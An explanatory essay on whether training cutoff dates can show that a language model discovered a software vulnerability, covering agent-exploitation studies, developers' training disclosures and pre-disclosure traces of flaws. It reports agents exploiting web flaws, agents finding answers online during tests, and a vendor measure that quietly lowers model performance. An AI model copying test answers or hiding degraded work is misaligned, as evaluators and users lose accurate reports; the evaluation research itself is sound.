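# Training cutoffs and the evidence that a language model has found a new software vulnerability

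## What the cutoff-date standard claims

Language models can search software for security flaws, but it is hard to measure how well they do it because developers train them on text from the public internet, where people write about known flaws. A model that points to a known flaw may have worked it out from the code, or it may be repeating something from its training. Evaluators therefore commonly test a model on flaws that became public after its training cutoff, the date its developer gives as the end of its training data, and count a success on such a flaw as a discovery.

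### Vulnerabilities, records and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading data they have no right to see or running commands on another person's machine. When someone reports one, the software's maintainers usually write a repair before they tell the public. In an open-source project, whose code anyone can read, the repair enters the project's history as a commit (a recorded change to the code), known as the fix commit. An advisory is a notice from the maintainers, or a company that distributes the software, that describes the flaw and lists the affected and repaired versions. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, with an identifier that everyone can use to refer to it.

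CVE-2023-41334, for example, is a flaw in Astropy, a Python package for astronomers. GitLab's *CVE-2023-41334* (2024) links to the project's advisory and the commit that fixed the flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-41334* (2024) gives the publication date as 18 March 2024, rates the severity as high and lists 5.3.3 as the fixed version. The identifier contains the year 2023 but the record was published in 2024, which is weak evidence that somebody knew of the flaw earlier.

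A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not know about or, more loosely, one they know about but have not yet fixed. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, where n is the number of days since disclosure. Some researchers write "one-day" for a public vulnerability that remains unpatched on a particular system.

Developers train a language model in stages. In the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents and code. Later stages use material such as worked examples and graded attempts at tasks to shape how it answers. A model has had exposure to a flaw if the material in any stage reveals something about that flaw, whether or not the model can recall the information afterwards. Contamination is a wider term for any route, other than the ability being tested, by which information about a test's answer reaches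 the model, including a web search during the test.

To test whether a model can find a flaw in source code, an evaluator typically gives it the code from before the fix and tells it to look for vulnerabilities. The model usually works as an agent, meaning that a program runs it in a loop, carries out its requests to open files or run commands, and returns the results. The model then names a place in the code and explains what is wrong there, and the evaluator compares that answer with the known flaw or checks it by running the software. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes a very simple set-up, in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic downloads the code of a browser or a database and runs a trivial script. Other tests give the agent a running copy of a website instead of source code.

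### The inference and its four dates

The standard combines two inferences. The first is that the model never saw the flaw, because it became public after the cutoff, and the second is that the model's success therefore shows discovery. The blog AI Beat expressed this reasoning in April 2026 when it wrote about N-Day-Bench, a monthly test built from recent advisories. It said that each flaw is public by now, but "the model couldn't have seen it during training".

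Four dates decide whether that is right:

- C, the stated cutoff: the date the developer gives as the end of the model's training data or knowledge.
- L, the last training date: the latest date of any material in any stage of training.
- F, the first public trace: the earliest public text or code change that reveals something about the flaw, whether or not anyone labelled it a security matter.
- D, the disclosure date: the date the evaluation uses for when the flaw became public, usually that of its CVE record or advisory.

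An evaluator who applies the standard checks that D is later than C, but the conclusion that the model never saw the flaw requires F to be later than L. A disclosure is itself a public trace, so F can never be later than D, and it is often earlier because fixes and bug reports tend to come out before the CVE record. L is normally no earlier than C, and it can be later because developers may go on training with newer material. Any flaw with F later than L therefore also has D later than C, but a flaw can have D later than C even when F is not later than L.

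In an invented example, a developer states a cutoff of 31 January. The maintainers of a program publish a fix commit on 10 February. The developer's last round of training uses material up to 15 May, and the CVE record appears on 20 June. The flaw passes the standard because the CVE record appears nearly five months after the stated cutoff. But the fix commit had been public for three months by 15 May, so the developer could have included it in the training material. It is unknown whether the developer did so, or whether the model retained anything from it.

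The arithmetic can be put generally:

F − L = (D − C) − (D − F) − (L − C)

The left side is the margin that matters. The right side starts with D − C, the margin the evaluator sees, and subtracts two lags, one between trace and disclosure and the other between stated cutoff and last training date. With the invented dates, in a non-leap year, the result is 140 − 130 − 104 = −94 days. The visible margin would have had to exceed 234 days, the sum of the two lags, for the check to guarantee anything. Both lags are usually unknown, so the visible margin alone is hard to interpret.

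The step from "never saw it" to "discovered it" also has a gap, because a model with no exposure to the flaw in training can still look it up during the test or receive a hint in its instructions. Both gaps were already present in two 2024 papers from the University of Illinois that did much to bring the standard into discussions of AI and hacking.

### The 2024 agent papers

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 public flaws, 14 from CVE records and one from an academic paper, and rebuilt the affected software in a closed environment. They asked agents to exploit the flaws, which goes further than finding them. Given the CVE description, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts, which is the 87% reported in headlines. Nine other models and two standard vulnerability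 scanners exploited none. Without the description, the GPT-4 agent exploited one flaw, though it correctly identified five.

GPT-4 might have succeeded by recalling the flaws from its training data, and Fang and colleagues used publication dates to address this possibility. They gave the model's knowledge cutoff as 6 November 2023, counted 11 flaws published after it, and reported success on nine of those, or 82%. They applied the cutoff-date standard directly to the Astropy flaw, writing that it was published after the cutoff and that GPT-4 could therefore write working code for something absent from its training data.

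The Astropy case also shows that the inference can fail, because information about a vulnerability may be public before the cutoff even when its CVE record is published later. Astropy's *Full Changelog* (2024), the project's public list of changes in each version, dates the repaired version 5.3.3 to 7 September 2023, two months before the cutoff that Fang and colleagues used and six months before the CVE record. One line under "Bug Fixes" names the affected function and notes that it now rejects invalid values of a particular argument, but does not mention security. This does not show that GPT-4 trained on the line or could have learned anything useful from it.

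The paper's cutoff date also looks doubtful. OpenAI stated in its announcement of GPT-4 Turbo that the model had knowledge of events up to April 2023, and Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, dates that announcement to 6 November 2023. The prices per token in the paper match those in the announcement, whereas the original GPT-4 cost two to three times as much, so the paper probably used GPT-4 Turbo and gave its launch date as the cutoff. If so, the error made the test stricter, because 13 flaws would have qualified under the April cutoff, two more than Fang and colleagues counted. A model that does not change after launch cannot have trained on anything published later, so the launch date is a safe outer limit for L, while the stated cutoff is not. The CVE records for the 11 later flaws were therefore very likely absent from training. The model could still have trained on anything public before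 launch, such as Astropy's September changelog.

Rohlf (2024), the critic who drew most notice, accepted in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that the cutoff mattered, since it is hard to tell reasoning from retrieval of training material, but he objected that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Each was linked from the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, and that entry was often the top search result. He thought Fang and colleagues' paper showed GPT-4 combining existing material. He proposed a test in which the model gets the description but no internet access. When he tried it on one flaw, GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. One informal attempt is weak evidence about GPT-4's ability. His objection to the design is much stronger, because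 a model with no exposure to a flaw in training can still copy the answer from a web page, and comparing C with D cannot detect this. Fang and colleagues had also withheld their prompts, at OpenAI's request, so outsiders could not check what the agent had looked up.

Rohlf mistakenly writes that the 11 flaws were "discovered" after the cutoff. The dates are publication dates, and Astropy's maintainers had released their fix two months before that cutoff.

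One result in the paper is evidence against recall. Fang and colleagues report that, without being given a description, the model correctly identified 55.6% of the flaws past the cutoff, compared with 33.3% overall. If it were relying on memory of its training data, the rate should have been lower for flaws past the cutoff. But 55.6% is five out of nine, and the set had 11 such flaws, so it is unclear what they counted. They also do not report removing the search tool for this comparison.

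In the same laboratory's next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) gave the agents no description of the flaws, divided the work between a planning agent and several specialists, and checked by hand that the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities. All 14 flaws were web vulnerabilities published between 1 February and 24 May 2024. The researchers chose only flaws published after GPT-4's stated cutoff, which they presented as the way to keep the flaws out of the training data. The team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts. In June 2024, IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) reported a figure of 53% from the first version of the paper, and CyberInsider's *AI chatbots can exploit zero day flaws when they work in tandem* gives the size of that version's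 set as 15 flaws.

This is better evidence of discovery than the earlier result, but some of the same doubts remain. Zhu and colleagues do not report searching for traces of the vulnerabilities that predate the CVE records. They also gave each specialist five or six documents gathered from the web "for the specific vulnerability at hand". Since each specialist handled one type of flaw, the phrase probably refers to that type, but it could refer to the particular flaw. Which one it refers to matters somewhat, because removing the documents cut the five-attempt success rate by a fifth.

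### New to whom

All 14 target flaws in that second paper had public CVE records, but its title calls them zero-days. Zhu and colleagues define a zero-day as a flaw unknown to the deployer of the system, and they simulate this by withholding the flaw's description from the agent. This is a reasonable way to simulate an attack on an unknown flaw, but it is easy to misread. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a later review, wrongly credits the agents with exploiting "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities".

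"Novel" has at least four meanings in this field, and a flaw can be novel in one sense but not the others.

A flaw may be unseen by the model, meaning that nothing in the model's training revealed it. This depends on the model, so the same flaw can be unseen by a model released in January but not by its successor released in December. The cutoff-date standard addresses only this one of the four meanings.

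A flaw may be undisclosed to the public. Every n-day fails this by definition, however recent it is.

In the strict sense, a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. This is different from a flaw that has not been publicly disclosed. Maintainers often know of a flaw for weeks but keep it private while they prepare a repair. A user can also describe a flaw on a forum that the maintainers never read, so that it is public, and possibly in a training set, while the maintainers remain unaware of it.

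Finally, a flaw may be new in the sense that nobody had described that type of mistake before. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a class of vulnerability from a specific instance of it. Their example is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Researchers had known about the class since at least 2011, but a 2021 attack on Microsoft used a new instance of it. Nearly all valuable finds are new instances of known classes, so a model can find flaws that nobody knew about without finding a new class.

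One recorded run shows why these distinctions matter. An agent testing a website-management program exploited a different flaw from the one in the CVE record, so the attempt counted as a miss. That result doesn't show whether anyone had already reported the other flaw. If nobody had, finding it was more novel than finding the recorded flaw would have been.

### Present use, and the case for the standard

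Comparing dates is now common practice well beyond security. In *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 177 papers with language-model experiments that appeared from 2023 to 2025 at the International Conference on Software Engineering, the field's leading venue. Of these, 58 discussed contamination as a threat to their results, rising from 6 of 32 papers in 2023 to 14 of 55 in 2024 and 38 of 90 in 2025, still less than half. Only three papers made contamination their main subject. Among the papers that tried to reduce the risk, a common remedy was to use test data created after the model's cutoff, which Williams and colleagues call temporal filtering.

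The term fits vulnerabilities loosely, because a vulnerability disclosed last month may be in code that is years old, whereas a programming exercise written last month is entirely new.

Evaluators still have good reasons to rely on dates. The check takes very little work, since advisories and CVE records carry dates and most developers state a cutoff. It also works at scale, as N-Day-Bench can scan 1,000 advisories for each run, although only 47 met its quality criteria in April 2026. Maintainers disclose new flaws all the time, which gives evaluators a steady supply of test cases, and the flaws are real ones from working software.

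Above all, the check needs no access to training data, which outsiders can rarely get. Researchers increasingly study models whose training data they cannot access. In the review by Williams and colleagues, the share of papers using a commercial model rose from 10 of 32 in 2023 to 66 of 90 in 2025. An evaluator of such a model cannot search its training data for a fix commit and has to rely on dates or the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no strategy removes the risk entirely when the training data are unavailable, and they recommend combining temporal filtering with other measures, such as removing duplicates and testing on several datasets.

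The check also removes a good deal of real contamination. The most informative text about a flaw (the advisory, the technical write-ups and any published exploit) mostly appears at or after disclosure. The training data may contain hundreds of pages about a flaw disclosed years before the cutoff, but only a single unlabelled changelog line about one that passes the check. If L is no earlier than C, the check never wrongly excludes a flaw, because any flaw it excludes had a public trace before training ended.

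## What a model's stated cutoff does and does not bound

The cutoff-date check is reliable only if the developer trained the model on nothing newer than the stated cutoff. Developers do not all mean the same thing by "cutoff", and some now publish figures showing that they kept collecting training data after their stated cutoff.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the large first stage, the developer trains the model on web pages, books and code gathered up to some date, after removing duplicates and poor material. Some developers then continue this training on a smaller and sometimes newer collection. The later stages, called post-training, are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning uses graded attempts at tasks to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

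Each training stage has its own data and therefore its own cutoff date. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pre-training data, and instruction examples, reinforcement-learning data and records of human preferences as post-training data. A developer can use newer material in the later stages. If it builds coding exercises from software projects as they stood last month, an exercise could contain a repaired function or the test that the maintainers wrote for the repair.

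A model's stated cutoff usually describes only the first stage of training, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026). Huang built an agent on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and it got full marks on the theory problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad in all five runs. The model's knowledge cutoff was January 2025 and the exam took place on 21 July 2025, so by the usual check the problems were new to it. But Google released the model on 19 February 2026, nearly seven months after the exam.

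Huang thinks it is too optimistic to conclude that there was no contamination. Because pre-training is expensive, developers commonly build several releases on the same pre-trained model and give each one new post-training. The cutoff stays the same while later training stages add newer material, so the risk of contamination lasts until release. Huang adds that nobody has published an agreed definition of a knowledge cutoff, and does not think it improper for a developer to train on later material.

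This is an outsider's account of common practice, and Huang has no evidence that Google trained on the exam. Google's dates fit the account. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), an unofficial compilation, gives Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, a January 2025 cutoff as well. Other developers' disclosures about their own training data provide better support.

### What developers mean by a cutoff

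Anthropic has published two dates for each of its models. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" is the date through which the broader range of training data extends. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed both dates for three models. The two dates were the same for one model and five months apart for the other two.

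An evaluator who takes the reliable date as C therefore builds in a lag of up to six months between C and L, the last training date. This is an easy mistake because "knowledge cutoff" on its own has also meant the reliable date. Anthropic defined it that way in 2025 in its Transparency Hub, where it publishes facts about its models. The company's pages have also been inconsistent. The May 2026 table listed a training data cutoff of January 2026 for two models, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, an Anthropic help page from the same month, listed that date for only one. The help page appears to have given Claude Sonnet 4.6's reliable date, August 2025, as the end of its training data. The current overview shows June 2026 for all four models it compares and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the two cutoffs.

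The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which comes closer to giving L itself than earlier kinds of document do. The summary follows the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which includes a field for the latest date on which the developer acquired or collected training data.

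OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company collected some data "no later than 6 August 2026". The wording is loose, but as an answer to the question of when collection ended, it must mean that collection ran until about then. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, states a knowledge cutoff of 30 April. The gap between the two dates, L − C, may therefore be as much as 98 days. A flaw with a CVE record from June would pass the usual check even though OpenAI was still collecting data two months later.

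The same pattern appears in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The table's stated cutoffs for both models come from secondary sources. The GPT-5.5 cutoff is from the unofficial compilation, and the Opus 5 cutoff is from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI news item.

| Model | Stated cutoff | End of the developer's web crawl | Latest training data | Release |
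|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | May 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 |

For the two OpenAI models, the stated cutoff falls close to the end of the web crawl, and other data arrived later. This roughly matches Huang's account, although OpenAI does not say which stage of training used the later data. For Opus 5, by contrast, the crawl itself continued past the reported cutoff and into the month of release. Not every model has data later than its crawl. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), the crawl and the latest data both end in August 2025, more than three months before release.

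These summaries are useful, but an evaluator cannot always get a date from them. Google (2026) filled in the date field for Gemini 3 Pro with the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, and added that it may update its models periodically. Read literally, this means that Google used nothing later than January 2025 at any stage, but Google may equally have copied in the only date it normally publishes. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that Google files a single document for a whole family of models, even where their training differed significantly. In its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab reports finding 80 summaries and counts 46 models that need one but seem to have none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6.

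### Security material in later training

The kind of later material matters a great deal in a test of vulnerability discovery, because three months of security advisories could spoil the result, while three months of new office documents would hardly affect it. Neither OpenAI's summary for Astra nor Anthropic's for Opus 5 names or rules out a vulnerability database, a collection of advisories or a set of security exercises. OpenAI lists source code and technical documentation among its training text, and mentions data that it and its vendors create to improve the model on "a wide variety of tasks". Anthropic mentions open-source software and datasets from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code and its history. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab, found that Anthropic describes its data only at a high level and names no individual dataset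 apart from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

In its system card for Opus 5, the report on testing that accompanies a release, Anthropic states that the model was "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". If so, Anthropic did not drill the model on vulnerability exercises, which rules out one of the more worrying kinds of exposure. The model could still have seen fixes in its ordinary training data, because a crawl of open-source software that ran until July 2026 could have picked up any fix commit published before then. Anthropic may also be disclosing less on this subject. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that Anthropic stopped giving certain details about contaminated training data in that card.

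The summaries also show a gap in the four-date comparison. Depending on users' settings, OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, and Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions. If a maintainer wrote a repair using one of these assistants with data sharing on, a description of the flaw could have entered a training set before any public trace of it existed. In that case F would be later than L, but the model would still have been exposed to the flaw. This is probably rare, but no check based on public dates would catch it, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether it has ever happened.

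### Effective cutoffs

A stated cutoff can also lead readers to overestimate what a model knows, because the model may not know everything up to that date. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source best matches. The same model may have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and for news articles.

Their method needs no access to the training data. It works on documents that exist in many dated versions, such as Wikipedia articles, and it uses perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it,

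perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Cheng and colleagues measured a model's perplexity on successive versions of the same documents and looked for the period in which it was lowest. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well, as it tends to with text it has trained on. If a model predicts the 2019 wording of many articles from one source better than the 2022 wording, its effective cutoff for that source is around 2019, whatever date the developer states.

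They found that effective cutoffs often differ considerably from stated ones, and they searched openly published training sets for the reasons. One reason is that new web crawls contain many old pages, including old copies of articles that have since changed. Another is the way developers remove duplicates. They try to keep one copy of each text, but the filter can miss near-identical versions, and when it catches them it may keep the older one. Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its Olmo models with their training data, points out that researchers can check such explanations directly when the data are open.

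Both causes tend to make a model's knowledge of a source end before the stated date. It can also end later, for instance if the developer states the reliable date or adds a newer copy of one source after finishing the main collection.

An early effective cutoff is still not safe to rely on in a novelty test. The method finds the period that most of a source's text resembles, but the standard depends on the latest document in the training data. A model could have an effective cutoff of 2023 for a code-hosting site and still have trained on one fix commit from 2025. Duplicate removal causes a further problem with code. A repair often changes only a few lines, so a filter might treat the flawed and repaired versions of a file as duplicates and keep either one. If it keeps only the flawed version, the training data will lack the repair, however long ago the maintainers published it. An effective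 cutoff later than the stated one is more useful to an evaluator because it is direct evidence that L is later than C.

### The WordPress plugin study

A study of flaws in WordPress plugins shows how these uncertainties affect a real test. WordPress is a program for running websites, and plugins are add-ons that anyone can write for it. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave the source code of four plugins with known flaws to agents running on six models. They tested each model on each plugin with five prompts and ran each prompt three times, which produced 360 reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the known flaw in 63% of its runs.

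They picked recent flaws to reduce the risk of contamination, and all four were disclosed between 15 September and 27 October 2025. But they could not be certain of the models' training cutoffs and assumed that these fell in the first half of 2025. The assumed date was too early for at least one model, since Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 for Opus 4.6. A cutoff at the end of August would be about two weeks before the first disclosure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the model in Huang's physics paper, was also among the six. Its January 2025 cutoff is well before the first disclosure, but Google released it almost four months after the last one.

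Neef and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out prior knowledge, but they argue that nothing indicates a leak. No model found the flaw disclosed on 15 September in the Responsive Lightbox plugin, and they write that a model would likely have detected it if the training data had leaked.

One missed flaw can't support that conclusion. The argument assumes that a model exposed to a flaw will report it, but a model may have trained on an advisory and retained nothing useful, or it may fail to connect what it retained with the code it is examining. Neef and colleagues offer two other explanations for the miss. The plugin cleans the user's input and then alters it again in a way that undoes the protection, and the models that examined this code saw the cleaning and concluded that the code was safe. The flaw also matters only if the site's administrator has switched on an option that is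 off by default. Models would probably miss a flaw this hard to recognise whether or not they had some exposure to it.

Some invented numbers show how little the miss is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model had exposure to the flaw. Suppose also that it would miss the flaw 98% of the time without exposure and 80% of the time with it. After a miss, the probability of exposure is

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.17

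so it has fallen only from 20% to 17%. If exposure almost guaranteed success, with a miss only 10% of the time, the probability would fall to about 2.5% and the argument would be a good one. The study has no measurement of that rate. Nor does it help much that the flaw went undetected in all 90 runs, because those runs came from only six models, and a model that has retained nothing will go on failing however often someone repeats the question.

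The miss also concerns one flaw, while the results come from the other three. Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 38 of its 60 runs, and since all 15 of its runs on Responsive Lightbox failed, it succeeded in 38 of the remaining 45, or 84%. Training data can easily contain one flaw and lack another. The best case for the inference is that Responsive Lightbox had the earliest disclosure date and so had the most time to enter a training set. Against that, W3 Total Cache, another of the four plugins, has at least 900,000 active installations to Responsive Lightbox's 100,000, and people may well have written more about its flaw. None of this shows that any model had seen the flaws. Their absence from training rests on the dates alone, and for several of the models those dates are uncertain. (In early trials some agents also found the vulnerability reports online, so Neef and colleagues told them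 not to browse.)

### Frozen weights

The date on which a copy of a model's weights was archived gives a firmer bound, because it does not depend on what the developer means by a cutoff. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. A copy stored on a known date cannot contain anything written afterwards, so an evaluator can use the archive date in place of L and require F to be later than it. This bound covers every stage of training, including stages the developer never mentions. It also covers private conversations, provided that nobody had written about the flaw anywhere before the archive date.

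Huang applies the same reasoning to the physics exam. Huang names only one of the many tests of models on the 2025 problems as both graded by humans and free of contamination. It was an earlier study that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best agent in that study scored 23.5 out of 30, and Huang's agent scored 30. Contamination may explain some of the difference, but the newer model is also likely to be better at physics.

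This approach delays testing, because a new model can be tested only on material that did not exist when the developer released it. Huang considers this impractical for exams because new models appear every few months. The delay is less of a problem for vulnerabilities, since new ones appear steadily. It is harder to make sure that no trace of them is older than the archive.

If a model has open weights, which anyone can download, outsiders can check the bound without relying on the developer's honesty. An evaluator downloads the file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The evaluator then lodges the hash with someone who can vouch for the date and later runs the test on a file with the same hash. Three of the six models in the WordPress study had open weights, and the researchers ran them on their own or a partner institute's machines.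 Testing those three on flaws that first became public after the weights did would have removed any need to guess at training cutoffs. Further training creates a new file, which needs a new date.

When a company runs the model on its own servers, the evaluator sends text to a named service and has to trust the company to keep the same weights behind that name. OpenAI offers snapshots, which it describes as a way to lock in a specific version of a model, but the only one it lists for GPT-6 Astra is the model's plain name, with no date. Its training summary for Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so an evaluator cannot be sure that the August date will hold for a later version. Anthropic has put dates in the names of some models, such as claude-opus-4-20250514. A dated name commits the developer more clearly to one version, but outsiders still cannot inspect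 the weights.

Neef and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the three commercial models. Usage limits on their subscriptions spread the tests over several weeks, and they could not rule out that a model had learned of a vulnerability through an update. They also could not tell whether subscribers at their price level got a weaker version of the service. That kind of doubt is worth taking seriously because the Simula analysis reports that Anthropic added a background measure to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that lowers performance on certain advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user.

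## Public traces of a vulnerability before its CVE record

An evaluator who knew a model's exact training cutoff would still need to know when information about a flaw first became public. The date on the CVE record is often later than that. By the time the record appears, the people who found the flaw, fixed it and distributed the software have usually written about it several times, and some of that writing was public from the start.

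### From first report to catalogue entry

Many of the best-documented recent examples come from libheif, an open-source library that other programs use to read HEIF and AVIF images (iPhones save photographs as HEIF). Researchers reported dozens of flaws in it during 2026. A flaw in such a library typically goes through the steps below, though many flaws skip some steps and the order varies.

| Step | Who can read it, and when | Location | Type of flaw | Trigger |
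|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report or issue | Everyone at once on a public tracker; only project members on a restricted one until it opens | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Mailing-list discussion | Everyone at once on an open list | Usually | Often | Sometimes |
| Fix commit | Everyone, once the maintainers publish the change | Yes | A reader can often work it out | Sometimes |
| Release note | Everyone, on release | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
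| Maintainers' advisory | Everyone, on publication | Often | Yes | Often |
| Distributor's notice | Everyone, when the distributor's package is ready | Rarely | Usually | Rarely |
| Reserved CVE identifier | Everyone can see that someone has taken the number | No | No | No |
| Published CVE record | Everyone, on publication | Often | Yes | Often |
| Later enrichment | Everyone, if it happens | Sometimes, through links to commits | Yes | Rarely |

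Anyone can read an issue in a public GitHub project as soon as someone posts it. Someone who finds a vulnerability can instead report it privately through GitHub, which keeps the report hidden until the maintainers publish an advisory. *CVE-2026-3949* (2026), a page from the Luxembourg incident-response centre CIRCL, reproduces a libheif record dated 11 March 2026. The record lists the function, source file and argument at fault. It also cites a GitHub issue, a comment and a fix commit that were already public, so an evaluator who dates the flaw to 11 March dates it too late.

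By contrast, details of the next flaw in the catalogue, CVE-2026-3950, were public before the maintainers had approved a fix. Debian, which distributes a widely used version of Linux, opened a bug report that linked to a public GitHub issue. According to the description there, an exploit was already available and the only patch was unofficial.

A fix commit reveals where the flaw is because it changes the code there. Readers can often work out the type of flaw too, for instance when the commit adds a check on the length of an input. If the maintainers include a test that reproduces the crash, the conditions that trigger it also become public. Linux kernel developers post proposed changes on public mailing lists, so people can read a fix before it enters the official code.

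Distributors often write about a flaw long after it becomes public. Debian keeps older versions of programs and copies individual fixes into them (backporting). Its *DSA-6417-1*, a security notice for libheif, covers 12 CVE records. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), a security company's account of its work on a libheif flaw, dates the notice to 8 August 2026. But one of those 12 records was published on 29 December 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68431* (2025). An evaluator who used the date of the Debian notice as the disclosure date for that flaw would be more than seven months late.

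An organisation that assigns CVE identifiers can reserve one before it publishes anything. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45788* (2026) and *CVE-2026-55420* (2026) cover two flaws in Discourse, a program for running web forums. GitHub reserved the first identifier on 13 May 2026 and the second on 16 June, then published both records on 9 July, 57 and 23 days later. A reservation doesn't make any details of the flaw public. Its date is also weak evidence of when somebody first knew of the flaw, because some organisations, including the Linux kernel's CVE team, reserve identifiers in batches for later use.

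Other organisations may add to a CVE record after it is published. The US National Vulnerability Database normally adds a severity score and a standard category for the flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026) shows the database's status for a libheif record of 18 September 2026 as "Deferred", so the database had not yet added its analysis. Readers probably lost little, because GitHub's description already traced the error through named functions. Distributors' additions can be more useful for dating a flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-47178* links to the finder's report, the maintainers' advisory, the commit that introduced the flaw in version 1.16.0 and the commit that fixed it in version 1.22.0.

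### When trackers open to the public

Google's syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel automatically, posts its crash reports on a public dashboard and public mailing lists, so anyone can read them before a fix exists.

OSS-Fuzz, another Google service, does similar testing for open-source projects but keeps its reports private at first. Under its *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, OSS-Fuzz publishes a report 90 days after notifying the project, or when the project releases a fix if that comes sooner. Maintainers can get up to 14 more days if they have already scheduled a patch. A variant of the rule keeps the report private for another 30 days after the patch. These reports are among the most revealing traces because they include a small input that causes the crash and the range of commits in which the flaw appeared. OSS-Fuzz publishes them on schedule even if nobody has requested a CVE identifier.

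Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero withholds the details until 30 days after the patch's release, to give users time to install it. Project Zero restricts new reports in its tracker at first, and a vendor who needs a short extension to finish a patch still faces publication by day 120 (Project Zero, 2019). In an open-source project, anyone can read the repaired code during the 30 days after the patch, even if nobody has published an explanation.

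Mozilla and the Chromium project, whose code underlies Google's Chrome, restrict access to reports of security bugs in their browsers until some time after they release the fix, but the fix enters a public code repository earlier.

Restricted trackers can also make a flaw's first public trace look older than it is. When a tracker makes an old report public, the page shows the filing date. Suppose a researcher files a report in January and the tracker makes it public in April. An evaluator who finds it in May may set F, the date of the first public trace, to January, and so exclude a flaw that outsiders could not read about until April. This mistake loses a usable test case but doesn't let in a contaminated one.

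The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page explains that the kernel's CVE team automatically assigns identifiers only after a fix is available and in a stable version of the kernel, and that it tracks each record by the commit of the original fix. Someone can ask for an identifier earlier, but ordinarily the fix is public before the record exists. F is then always earlier than D, the disclosure date, and the evaluator only has to find out by how much.

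The lag between a fix and its CVE record can be long, because any user can ask the team to assign an identifier to a fix it overlooked. According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but this is often not evident when a developer fixes it. The team therefore assigns identifiers generously, but it still expects to miss some fixes and advises users to assume that changes without an identifier may matter for security. So a test set built from kernel CVE records will probably include some ordinary bugs and omit some real vulnerabilities whose fixes are in the kernel's history.

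### Silent fixes and the libheif case

A silent fix is a repair that maintainers publish without labelling it as a security fix. Some do this to avoid alerting attackers, and others don't know that the bug was a security problem. Either way, the changed code is public, but no catalogue lists a date for the fix.

Hacktron reported such a case in 2026, involving libheif, a library that Discourse uses indirectly to process uploaded images. On 23 July it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a packaged copy of Discourse and asked it to look for security problems in the libheif inside. The model found that this version of libheif lacked some fixes that the project had already made. According to Hacktron, the project had changed the vulnerable code in 2025, in a commit that did not mention security, and the flaw never received a CVE identifier. Hacktron thinks this might be why Debian had not backported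 the fix in time.

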